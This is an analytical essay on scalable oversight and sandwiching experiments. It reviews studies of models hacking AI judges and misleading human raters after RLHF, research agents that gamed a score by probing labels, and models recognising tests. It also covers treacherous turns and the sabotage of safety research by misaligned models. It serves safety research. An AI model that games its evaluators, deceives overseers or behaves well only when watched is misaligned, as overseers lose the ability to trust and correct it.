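Experts in a sandwiching programme only review the outcome, but the designers learn something from each review. If the experts report that a medical model gives dangerous advice about drug interactions, the designers can add a step that asks about them, and the next group of non-experts will do better. The protocol then contains a piece of expert knowledge, but it may be no better at exposing dangers that no expert has pointed out.

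Luck can have the same effect even if the designers see nothing but a score. Suppose they test 20 useless variants of a protocol and accept a 5% risk of a false positive each time. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one variant appears to work is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The winning variant may also look better than it is. If judges' true accuracy is 70% with every variant, and each variant gets a separate set of 100 questions, the best of the 20 will score about 79% on average.

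Requiring significance at the 0.25% level for each test would bring the risk of any false success back to about 5%. But the designers would have to count every variant they tried, including those they dropped after an informal look. A stricter threshold also would not correct for expert knowledge that has already gone into the design.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this problem in 2021 when he commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal. He thought researchers could develop a system that doesn't fool easily fooled people, then use people who are harder to fool to check whether the method had really worked. This would work only if the researchers didn't try too many times or use too capable a system. A sufficiently capable system could fool the second group too.

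### Convenient features of the task

Many oversight experiments give judges two answers, one of which is certain to be right. A judge who finds a flaw in the argument for one answer can choose the other without any other reason to believe it. A protocol could therefore raise accuracy just by helping judges eliminate an option. Researchers could test for this by adding questions where both answers are wrong and letting judges reject both. If the protocol works only by elimination, judges will often accept a wrong answer to these questions.

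Verified quotations are another convenience of the test setting. A method could get better results by helping debaters find more striking quotations, even if judges were no better at following an argument. To test for this, researchers could ask questions that are hard to answer with a quotation, such as whether a character in a story ever repaid a loan. If he didn't, there may be no sentence that says so, and the honest debater will have little to quote. Researchers could also remove the software's verification marks and measure how much judges' accuracy drops.

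A protocol may succeed on familiar exam questions by prompting the model to recall a standard answer. To check for this, researchers can change a detail so that the standard answer becomes wrong. In a question about treating high blood pressure, for example, they could specify that the patient is pregnant, which rules out some common drugs. A protocol that relies on recall will tend to produce the standard answer anyway.

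### Training against one judge

Training a model on a judge's verdicts rewards whatever the judge approves of, including wrong answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how quickly and how far models learn to exploit this. Wang trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics problems. In each run, a fixed judge model rated every solution without seeing the correct answer, and its rating was the only reward. Wang tested 12 pairings of trained model and judge, using eight judges in total.

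To measure the damage, let *F*₀ be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts before training and *F* the share it accepts later. The fooled fraction is

(*F* − *F*₀) / (1 − *F*₀).

It is 0 if training has made no difference and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. The table shows the results for the smaller model. The first two columns of figures compare its answers to 200 new problems before training and after 150 steps.

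| Judge | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Fooled fraction late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 0.83 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
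| Qwen, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |

Most of the wrong answers were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. The strongest judge accepted one in which every step was right until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

No pairing raised accuracy by more than four percentage points. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason for its lack of progress. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, but its accuracy didn't collapse as it had under the weaker judges.

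Wang tested whether the depth and speed of judge hacking depend on the judge's own ability or on the gap between the judge and the model in training. Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones ended up with lower fooled fractions (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). For the size of the gap, the correlation was −0.30 and the interval included zero.

The speed results are also evidence against the gap explanation. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was further ahead of the 0.5-billion model than the 7-billion judge was of the 1.5-billion model, yet its fooled fraction reached one half about 3.5 times sooner. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges weaker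 than the model, which is the case that matters for scalable oversight.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied that case at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on harder mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained passages that impersonated the judge or a critic.

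The researchers then added a critic, played by the same model, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when they trained on correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer.

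But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited its critiques to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge further, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed even though it could see the solution. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

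### Training on human approval

People have exploitable weaknesses too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer two-option QuALITY questions and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Models trained on human judgments provided the reward for the question answering. The reward for programming depended on passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

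People then judged answers from before and after training. For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Training made people approve answers more often but barely changed how many were correct.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
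|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, human verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used invented or selectively chosen evidence more convincingly. Incorrect programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

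Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model. Methods that catch deliberately introduced misalignment may therefore miss misleading behaviour that arises on its own during training.

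However, the study has a serious weakness. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, found that the study's code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, according to GPT-4o. The reward models didn't see the stories at all. In a rerun of the original set-up, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

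Chandna and his co-authors reran one of the two question-answering settings with full stories, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no reward hacking. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. The original team replied that they had limited the information deliberately because human evaluators also have too little.

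The original evaluators accepted more wrong answers, so the study is good evidence that training can make errors more convincing when the reward can't track whether answers are correct, but weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. Developers normally give the model the text that the questions are about.

### AI agents that search for methods

AI agents can try far more variants than human designers. In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. Two people had spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

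The 97% comes from a test that the agents could take as often as they liked. Some tried many random starting points, kept the best result and built the next round on it. They also extracted correct labels from the scores by changing the answer to one test question at a time and checking whether the score rose. On code, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they didn't need the weak model's labels.

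The gains carried over only partly to new tasks and models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, developed on chat data, recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code. The researchers allowed some retuning of its settings for the new data. A second method recovered 75% on mathematics but worsened performance on code. The team also tried one of the leading methods on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 and found no significant improvement.

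A follow-up in August had better results on a different problem. Agents looked for training methods that reduce ten known alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, as measured by public benchmarks. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for proposals by six human researchers. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their methods after seeing a score, so the comparison favours the agents.

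According to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. An AI monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic expects that the monitor caught most of them, because current models still tend to reveal such attempts in their reasoning. The team didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

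### Guarding against overfitting

The evidence is strongest for held-out tasks. In the April experiment, they showed that a method that worked on chat and mathematics failed on code. But harder questions of the same type aren't enough. On mathematics, one agent had noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right. On code, agents worked out which model had written each program and which models tended to be correct. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that methods based on these patterns also passed tests on harder problems, because those problems had the same patterns. The held-out task needs to come from a different domain or remove the feature that researchers suspect the method relies on.

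A fresh judge that played no part in training can catch some of the answers that fooled the original judge. Wang showed a Llama model wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge gave fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18, so they had almost no special tendency to fool the Llama model. Answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges gave fractions from 0.07 to 0.36. A fresh judge therefore helps least with the errors that are hardest to detect. It also stops being fresh once designers use its verdicts to choose methods.

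Pre-registration makes it harder to hide repeated attempts. Wang screened eight ways of predicting how deeply training would fool a judge. The best predictor had a correlation of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.76 for the judge's basic ability to tell right from wrong. Wang fixed this predictor's formula before testing it on three new judges, where its average error was about twice that of the basic measure. Three judges are too few to settle which predictor is better, but the apparent advantage of the one picked from eight candidates disappeared in the new test.

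Limiting expert checks reduces both lucky passes and leakage of the experts' answers. If designers check three useless variants instead of 20, the chance that at least one falsely succeeds falls from 64% to 14%. For the automated agents, however, a limit helped only when it was as low as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still found the same tricks. Telling designers only whether a method passed would leak less than giving them an exact score, since changing one answer would rarely change the verdict.

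Such limits also slow real progress, because designers learn less about what went wrong. One compromise is to let them consult experts freely on some tasks while reserving a separate task and group of experts for a single final test. If the method fails and the designers revise it, they need a new task for the next final test.

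## What sandwiching results imply for superhuman systems

Even when an oversight method passes a final test that nobody tuned it for, the experts who scored the test had to be better than the model at the task to judge the result. Developers want to use the method on systems that are better than every expert, so they need some reason to think it will also work on those systems.

### Cotra's argument

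Cotra offered a reason in an appendix to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), the post in which she proposed sandwiching. Her argument has these premises:

- A method lets less capable people get the same performance from a model as more capable people can.
- The method does this in several domains, and for overseers at several levels of ability.
- No expert knowledge has leaked into the method.
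- Going from a model slightly worse than the best humans to one slightly better is much like the steps already tested.

The conclusion is that the method will probably keep working just past human level. Cotra left the last premise implicit, writing only that there would be "no particular reason" to expect it to stop working at that point.

The argument is appealing because the experts in a sandwiching experiment don't help the overseers. If a method lets a student supervise a model with a graduate's ability, and a graduate supervise a model with a professor's ability, it should also let a professor supervise the next model, even if no person knows more than that model does. The conclusion is also modest, because Cotra's argument covers only models slightly better than people. She hoped that researchers could do most of the development while experts could still check the results, and was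 very unsure what checking would look like for more capable models.

### How much of it the experiments support

Non-experts have come close to expert performance mainly when all they lacked was knowledge of a text. Even then, they may have done well partly because the model was weak. Recchia and colleagues conclude that people in earlier experiments probably contributed knowledge that the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Gabriel Recchia also describes a QuALITY conversation in which the participant asked for the passage behind the model's answer and noticed that it supported a different answer. He thinks people helped on QuALITY because they read better than the language models of 2022. People got information from the model that they couldn't have found in time by themselves, but they could also correct its misreadings, which they may not be able to do with a superhuman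 system.

No method has worked equally well across domains and levels of ability. Debate helped human judges much less when they lacked subject knowledge than when they just couldn't read the story a question was about, and the weakest model judges gained nothing from it when they could see the whole question. If debate only works with judges above some level of ability, researchers can switch to a better model judge, but human overseers will stay about as able as they are now while the systems improve.

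Some domains may not suit sandwiching. In a comment on Cotra's post, Charlie Steiner imagined lay workers who mostly oppose abortion and experts who mostly favour abortion rights. A method that got the workers' model to reproduce the experts' answers would override the workers' values rather than correct their mistakes. The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that the values that matter most for avoiding disaster are so obvious that people don't think of them as moral questions. For example, nobody needs an ethicist to know that an AI shouldn't give its user a heart attack so that they might fall on the positive feedback button. That seems right about catastrophes, but it doesn't solve the problem for questions on which informed people disagree.

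It is hard to keep expert knowledge out of a sandwiching experiment. Cotra said she should have emphasised more that no data from the experts may enter the training. Designers can let some in when they revise a protocol after each expert review. The model may also already have expert knowledge, because its training text includes experts' writing and its developers may have trained it on experts' labels. The right prompt can get a model to answer like a competent doctor because competent doctors wrote some of its training text, but no superhuman doctor wrote any of it. Cotra's original problem, getting a model to use what experts have written, is a real one, but a method that solves it may not bring out knowledge that no human has ever written down.

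### Going past the best humans

In a sandwiching experiment, the experts who check the answer understand why it is right, so an explanation in human terms exists and a good protocol only has to help non-experts find it. A superhuman model may use concepts that no human has, so there may be no such explanation for its answers.

Magfrump, a reader of Cotra's post, suggested that the severity of a drug's side effects might depend on 15 facts about the patient, combined by a small neural network with 5,000 parameters. A model could learn this pattern from patients' posts online even if medical science had never described it. If an overseer asked why the drug was dangerous for a particular patient, the accurate answer would be a long calculation. The model could give a simpler explanation, but the overseer couldn't tell whether it matched the calculation. The overseer could test the prediction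 by watching what happens to patients, but only after some of them had taken the drug. Cotra expected that outcomes would eventually stop being a safe check, because AI systems could tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to observe outcomes.

The gap may also be far larger than any researchers have tested. Cotra's conclusion is about a model slightly better than the best humans, and development might pass through that stage very quickly. Yudkowsky points out in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Go is an extreme case, since the program can determine who won from the rules and play an enormous number of games. But even a model that is only slightly better than experts overall could be far better at one part of a task, such as persuading the person who checks it.

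In his comments on Cotra's draft, Yudkowsky wanted researchers to list the conditions that might hold during an experiment and fail later, instead of announcing that they had solved the problem. For example, the AI might be too weak to model human psychology in detail, the researchers might have applied only a little optimisation, or the AI might have faced the same kinds of situation in testing as in training. The amount of optimisation matters, since Wang's weakest judges accepted almost every wrong answer once a model had trained against them.

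Finally, once a model surpasses every expert, an oversight method that stops working may keep producing the same confident verdicts, with no low score to reveal the failure.

### One generation overseeing the next

In a 2025 exchange with Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued that if each generation of AI helps people oversee the next, nobody has to cross a large capability gap in one step. He compared the process to mathematical induction. The starting case is Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which he considers well aligned, and he took Bowman's sandwiching experiment as evidence that the step from one model to the next works. He also expects AI to take 5 to 20 years to pass through the range of human ability, which would leave time to learn from mistakes.

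Another participant objected that people and models in Bowman's experiment had complementary strengths, but that people will have much less to add once AI is better at nearly everything. The reply also depends on several other assumptions.

One assumption is that the gaps between successive models stay small. Hubinger doubted this because AI progress looks exponential on some measures, such as METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. If ability grows exponentially, the gaps keep growing. A researcher who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, replied that this depends on the unit of measurement. Progress is closer to a straight line on that index and on ratings based on how often one model beats another.

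The same researcher showed how each doubling in task length could still be the same amount of improvement. Suppose an older model completes one-hour tasks half the time, and a newer one completes two-hour tasks half the time. If a two-hour task splits into two one-hour pieces, the older model will complete both about a quarter of the time. On this view, each doubling raises the success rate on the longer tasks from a quarter to a half, whatever the starting length. Hubinger wasn't convinced that tasks always split this way, especially the task of overseeing a system smarter than the overseer.

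Neither unit measures how often an older model, using a given protocol, can find a newer model's mistakes, which is what matters here. Finding those mistakes could get harder even if the newer model's lead on benchmarks stayed constant, or stay easy while the lead grew.

The reply also assumes that each overseer is trustworthy. Hubinger's main worry was that a misaligned model could sabotage safety research even if it couldn't take over the world itself. If developers used it to help build a more capable successor, it could align the successor with its own aims and leave the takeover to that system. He thought some sabotage, such as flipping a sign in an experiment, would take so little reasoning that reading the model's written reasoning might not expose it. Others in the discussion thought careful cross-checking would force a saboteur to reason much more, which would make it easier to catch.

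An older model's checks on a newer one also can't replace the independent ground truth that people lack. Longterm Wiki's *Scalable Eval Approaches* cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that AI judges can at best halve the number of correct labels needed to measure a frontier model's accuracy. If researchers needed 1,000 labels without a judge, they would still need at least 500 with one. The proof applies only to using a judge to measure accuracy, so it doesn't rule out a protocol that makes the judge better.

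Nobody has yet tested the process without people. Hubinger reported that Anthropic still relied extensively on direct human review to catch alignment problems. So far, people have therefore overseen each generation with some help from AI, and this experience can't show what would happen if people could no longer follow the work.

### Models that expect to be checked

A model might also do well in an experiment because it predicts that someone will check its work. If it can detect that it is in a sandwiching study, it can give honest answers there and misleading ones elsewhere. In the extreme case, which researchers call a treacherous turn, a system cooperates while its developers can correct it and turns against them once they can't.

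Cotra accepted much of this objection. She was very uncertain how relevant her proposal would be to treachery, and she considered it a weakness that none of her projects aimed to expose it. But she argued that few other kinds of research addressed treachery directly, and that much of the risk came from more ordinary failures. She also expected small-scale treachery to appear first in models too weak to do catastrophic harm, and thought researchers working on real alignment problems would be well placed to find and study it there. In 2022, after arguing that naive safety efforts would probably end in an AI takeover, she was still fairly optimistic about using sandwiching to test careful versions of debate and similar methods.

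Her expectation about early warnings is plausible, because weak models should make clumsy attempts before strong models make good ones. These warnings help only if researchers recognise them and don't simply train the models until the attempts are no longer visible.

Yudkowsky was more positive about Cotra's draft than she had expected, but he said that checking a model with people who are hard to fool works only while the model doesn't anticipate them. He wanted researchers to find out what a model was thinking, which might at least give developers "a couple of warning lights". But a sufficiently capable system could hide its thoughts without revealing that it intended to, and he feared that developers in a race would ignore the warnings anyway.

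Hubinger thought that if a model was already trying to evade the tools for examining it, it was too late. He valued the tools for showing what was happening during training, early enough for developers to avoid producing a deceptive model. Cotra worried that training could then reward models for looking good on the tools. Hubinger considered that risk manageable because the training algorithm, unlike a deceptive model, isn't smart enough to fool a good overseer. On either view, adding more experts at the end of a sandwiching study doesn't solve the problem, because they still see only how the model behaves when it expects them to be checking.

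By 2026, developers were trying to measure and reduce models' ability to recognise tests. Petri is Anthropic's tool for auditing models in simulated situations. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, version 2.0 reduced models' awareness of being evaluated by 47.3% in January 2026, using a classifier that rates how realistic a scenario is. With that reduction, a model that had recognised 40 of 100 tests would still recognise about 21. A model that noticed a test without showing it might not be counted. The finding makes Cotra's problem more pressing, since good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about a model that can often identify tests, but it doesn't show that models behave well because they recognise tests.

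Sandwiching studies are probably among the easier tests for a model to recognise, because few real users ask a model to defend one of two answers about a science-fiction story to someone who isn't allowed to read it. This matters less when the experimenter tells the model to lie, because the judge then faces deception whether or not the model knows it is in a test. But a model could deliberately lie badly to seem harmless, which would make the protocol look effective. Researchers would struggle to distinguish this from a lack of ability, as in the pilots with code.

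### Clients, lawyers and engineers

For centuries, people have hired experts whose work they can't check, and Wentworth regarded this as a large body of evidence about sandwiching. In the comments on her post, Cotra had written that few people had worked on the problem, so nobody knew whether it was "pretty easy" or "very hard". Wentworth answered with the example of a business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. He expected them to write a worse contract together than an owner who was also a legal expert would write alone. He had seen the same thing happen with product designers who couldn't program and with people who took out mortgages they didn't understand. He thought there was an 80% chance that nobody could solve the sandwiching problem in a general way without major conceptual progress.

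Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied directly to the lawyer example by suggesting that the owner might do as well as the expert after studying the relevant law for a year. No business can spend that long on a question, but AI might be able to imitate the year of study by having a huge number of copies of a person each think briefly about part of the question.

Cotra explained the idea with the example of a house search. One copy of the buyer could check a neighbourhood's safety, another could check its prices, and a third could combine such reports into an assessment of the neighbourhood. Further copies would compare the assessments. Wentworth said that this assumed problems could be split up, and Cotra agreed. The scheme works only if "How good is the AI's proposed action?" can be broken into questions of manageable size. A house search is easy to split because someone can look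 up prices without knowing about safety. A contract is harder, because a definition on page 2 can change the meaning of a penalty on page 40.

Wentworth's examples are good evidence that talking to an expert doesn't give people an expert's results. They are weaker evidence about protocols that no client could use. A client can't make a lawyer forget a conversation and answer again, have two copies of the same lawyer argue opposite sides, or retrain the lawyer after each mistake. But clients also get a lot of help that wouldn't exist for a superhuman system. Other lawyers can review a contract, courts can punish negligence, and professional bodies can exclude incompetent lawyers. All of these depend on experts who are about as able as the lawyer. If clients often get poor results even with this support, overseers without it would need protocols that help a great deal.

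The lawyer in his examples may be honest and skilled and still write the wrong contract because the owner can't say what the business needs. Most debate experiments leave out this difficulty.

### What failures and successes show

If overseers fail to catch a weak model's mistakes, a stronger model could presumably mislead them in the same ways and probably in others. Success with a weak model is less informative, because people who expect a method to fail only above human level also expect it to work now.

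Suppose, for example, that researchers think a method has a 30% chance of working on superhuman systems. If the method would work on them, it has a 90% chance of passing a test on today's models, and if it wouldn't, it still has a 60% chance. A pass then raises the researchers' estimate from 30% to 39%, while a failure lowers it to 10%.

But experiments can also fail because the participants were careless or the models were poor, and succeed because the task was too easy or the model was bad at lying. The table shows what happens if half of all experiments have a flaw that determines the result regardless of the method.

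| Quality of the experiments | Estimate after a success | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| All sound | 39% | 10% |
| Half fail whatever the method | 39% | 25% |
| Half succeed whatever the method | 34% | 10% |

A failure is stronger evidence than a success only if the experiment gave the method a fair chance. When experiments often fail for irrelevant reasons, a failure is weak evidence, and a success can be stronger. For example, debate only tied with consultancy when GPT-4 made the arguments, but anyone who had abandoned debate because of that result would have given up on it too early.

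Debate is particularly prone to this kind of false failure because it uses the model as a helper as well as an opponent, and a more capable model might make a better case for the right answer. A failure is better evidence against a method when its cause would persist or grow with a more capable model. Cross-examination, for example, misses mistakes that a model makes consistently. A more capable model would make fewer of them, but a deceptive one could more easily keep its false answers consistent, so cross-examination alone can't be enough.

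### Evidence that would strengthen the inference

The most useful result would be accuracy that holds steady as the gap between the model and its overseers widens. If a protocol gives 85% accuracy when the model is slightly ahead and 84% when it is far ahead, that is better evidence about how the protocol will perform at a still wider gap than 92% at one small gap. Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* wanted researchers to argue or show that the human work wouldn't grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each task took people 10 or 100 times longer. A protocol that stayed accurate only because people spent ten times as long on each answer would fail this test.

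Researchers could also predict results by fitting a trend to older models and publishing an estimate for a model not yet released, including the point at which they expect the method to fail. An accurate prediction of failure would also count in their favour, since it would suggest that they understood what the method depends on. The estimates that Engels and colleagues made for a gap wider than any they had tested could be checked, because stronger models should now make it possible to play the games across that gap.

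Cotra suggested that when no experts are better than the model, researchers could give the same assistance to two groups of different ability. For example, top hedge fund analysts and ordinary people would both use the best available tools to supervise a model that picks stocks better than anyone. If the results depend on the method rather than the supervisors' ability, the two groups should end up with similar models. But this would also happen if both groups simply accepted whatever the AI told them, so the researchers would have to plant errors and see whether both groups caught them.

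The objection about unknown concepts is testable in games, where programs are already superhuman and the rules determine who won. Cotra proposed building tools that would let professional Go players learn new ideas from AlphaGo Zero. If the players won more games, people would have learned something that no human knew before, and the evidence wouldn't depend on any expert's opinion. To test oversight as well, some of the lessons would have to be false but convincing, and the players would have to reject those before trying them in a game.

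## Using the evidence to choose oversight research

Funders, AI laboratories and public institutes can't pay for every experiment that would make oversight results more convincing. They have to choose between more studies with human judges, cheaper studies with model judges, and new question sets. They could also pay researchers to train models with a protocol, or to work out in theory when honest debaters should win. Or they could fund work other than oversight protocols, such as tools for examining what happens inside a model.

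### Practice, model internals or a handover

Cotra proposed sandwiching mainly as practice for what people will eventually have to do. Engineers often make progress by building prototypes and fixing them, and she wanted alignment research to work the same way. Researchers would gain know-how before mistakes could be catastrophic.

She also thought the work could employ many people, because one lead researcher could direct a large sandwiching team, whereas conceptual alignment research requires a kind of inspiration that few people have. She estimated that a good software engineer could retrain in 6 to 12 months, and that the field could absorb perhaps 1% or 5% of all machine learning activity. This case was strongest in 2021, when nobody had tried sandwiching. Another debate experiment in which the judge can't read the story would provide much less new practice.

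Yudkowsky and Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have preferred to learn what was happening inside the model. Yudkowsky complained that GPT-3 clearly contained medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model use it. Hubinger called transparency research on language models the most valuable direction within standard machine learning. He also worried that most of the work in a project on medical advice would go into details specific to medicine, and he preferred to ask researchers to make GPT-3 answer honestly.

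Cotra replied that people working on honesty would probably end up correcting mistakes anyone could notice, which Hubinger thought was a good point. She also doubted that tools for inspecting a model would work once it used concepts people lack. Debate and critiques have the same problem, so her doubt isn't a reason to prefer them. Evidence from inside a model can also be fragile. For example, the detector Wen's team tried hardly worked on a model that had learned on its own to mislead.

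A third group expects people to stop overseeing AI research altogether. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers how developers could hand AIs nearly all the work of building safe successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. Redwood recommends handing over to systems no better than top human experts, because more capable ones would be harder to align and more likely to scheme. The first systems could be imperfect, as long as they were good enough to make their successors more trustworthy.

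The post tentatively estimates a better than 90% chance that such systems would manage the risks, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers. But it mostly assumes that developers have separately ruled out scheming, and it describes a rushed handover as hugely risky.

If Redwood is right, human oversight only has to work up to about the level of the best experts, which is roughly the limit of what sandwiching can test. But the AI systems would have to be good at research strategy and other confusing work that is very hard to check. That is a reason to fund experiments on open-ended tasks instead of more exam questions.

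### What the UK AI Security Institute asked for

The UK government's AI Security Institute has published a long list of experiments it would like to see. Its *Cognitive Science* includes questions about whether to give more weight to confident judges, let judges discuss their verdicts or allow them more time. Some of these questions already have partial answers. For example, Carro's team got much better verdicts from groups of judges by weighting their votes.

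UK AISI's requests for human tests of specific protocols are newer. One is for prover-estimator debate, in which one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Another is for cross-examination, a form of debate in which a debater can question an earlier copy of the opponent, making it risky to change the meaning of a word halfway through. Cross-examination is hard to test with human debaters because nobody can restore a person's earlier state of mind. UK AISI also asks for studies of people who audit AI agents' work, where almost everything they see is harmless and the code may be unfamiliar.

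These requests were part of the Alignment Project, an international fund that UK AISI launched in July 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that the launch came a week after the White House called for similar funding. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications in the first round and total funding of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the fund. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so a typical one could pay for several human studies of the size described earlier.

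Many of the questions in the call concerned scalable oversight and debate, but UK AISI said this partly reflected its own teams' past work and wasn't a ranking of importance. The announcement describes three of the 60 projects. One is a system designed to judge the reliability of information, another applies economic theory to AI incentives, and the third aims to make training more predictable. None is a study of human judges, but three examples are too few to tell how the rest of the money was divided.

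UK AISI at first expected to reopen applications in summer 2026. *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who want to run the human studies on its list may therefore need to find funding elsewhere.

### What a safety case would need from experiments

UK AISI chooses its research questions partly by working backwards from a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours and sends back a paper. The developers have trained it through debate to give correct answers and continue this training while it is in use.

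The argument has four main claims, and oversight experiments are directly relevant to only part of it.

| Claim | Main evidence needed | What experiments could add |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can | Proof that good play is computationally feasible, and a guarantee that the agent isn't avoiding strategies that would earn more reward | Whether training levels off, and whether researchers can detect a model that holds back |
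| An agent that debates well is nearly always correct | Proof that a short debate gives the same result as exploring every argument, and accurate judges | How often judges are wrong, and on what kinds of question |
| Its error rate stays low in use | Continued training, correctly set up | Whether the training keeps up as the agent's tasks change |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | Analysis of possible attacks, and limits on what the agent can do | How many bad actions an attack takes |

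Human studies matter most for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates on questions with known answers, but warn that the results might not carry over to questions nobody can check. They expect random mistakes by judges to cancel out during training, so systematic mistakes are the danger.

Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between mistakes that vary from judge to judge and mistakes that all the judges share. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time in each of two studies, but in the first each judge gets a different tenth of the debates wrong, while in the second they all choose the wrong answer in the same tenth. Training on the second group's verdicts would teach the agent those wrong answers. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to have several people judge each debate and to report how often those judges make the same mistake.

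A low average error rate may also not be enough to support the fourth claim. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the agent will almost never make 50 in one run. But if it behaves perfectly in four runs out of five and takes 50 bad actions in the fifth, its average is still 1%. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre after each run to stop errors from building up, but this wouldn't prevent sabotage within a single run.

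They don't think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. They have no reliable way to show that an agent isn't holding back, and no evidence yet that small errors in the judges' probabilities won't change the outcome of a whole debate. They add that most earlier experiments used QuALITY and simple protocols.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally, because alignment researchers have tended to use them to justify finished systems. In industries where failures can kill people, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism is a fair warning to developers, but Buhl and colleagues do use their sketch early, to identify missing research.

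### What laboratories use

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* claims that no frontier laboratory has a documented case of using scalable oversight protocols in production. Most of the laboratories' own research described so far is consistent with this claim. Bowman and colleagues present their experiment at Anthropic as a proof of concept, and the debate studies at Google DeepMind were also research experiments. The nearest thing to an exception is OpenAI's work on critics. When OpenAI announced its code critic in 2024, it said it was starting to integrate similar models into human data labeling for RLHF. This statement of intent doesn't show how widely OpenAI went on to use them. Laboratories also don't publish everything about how they train models, so undocumented use is possible.

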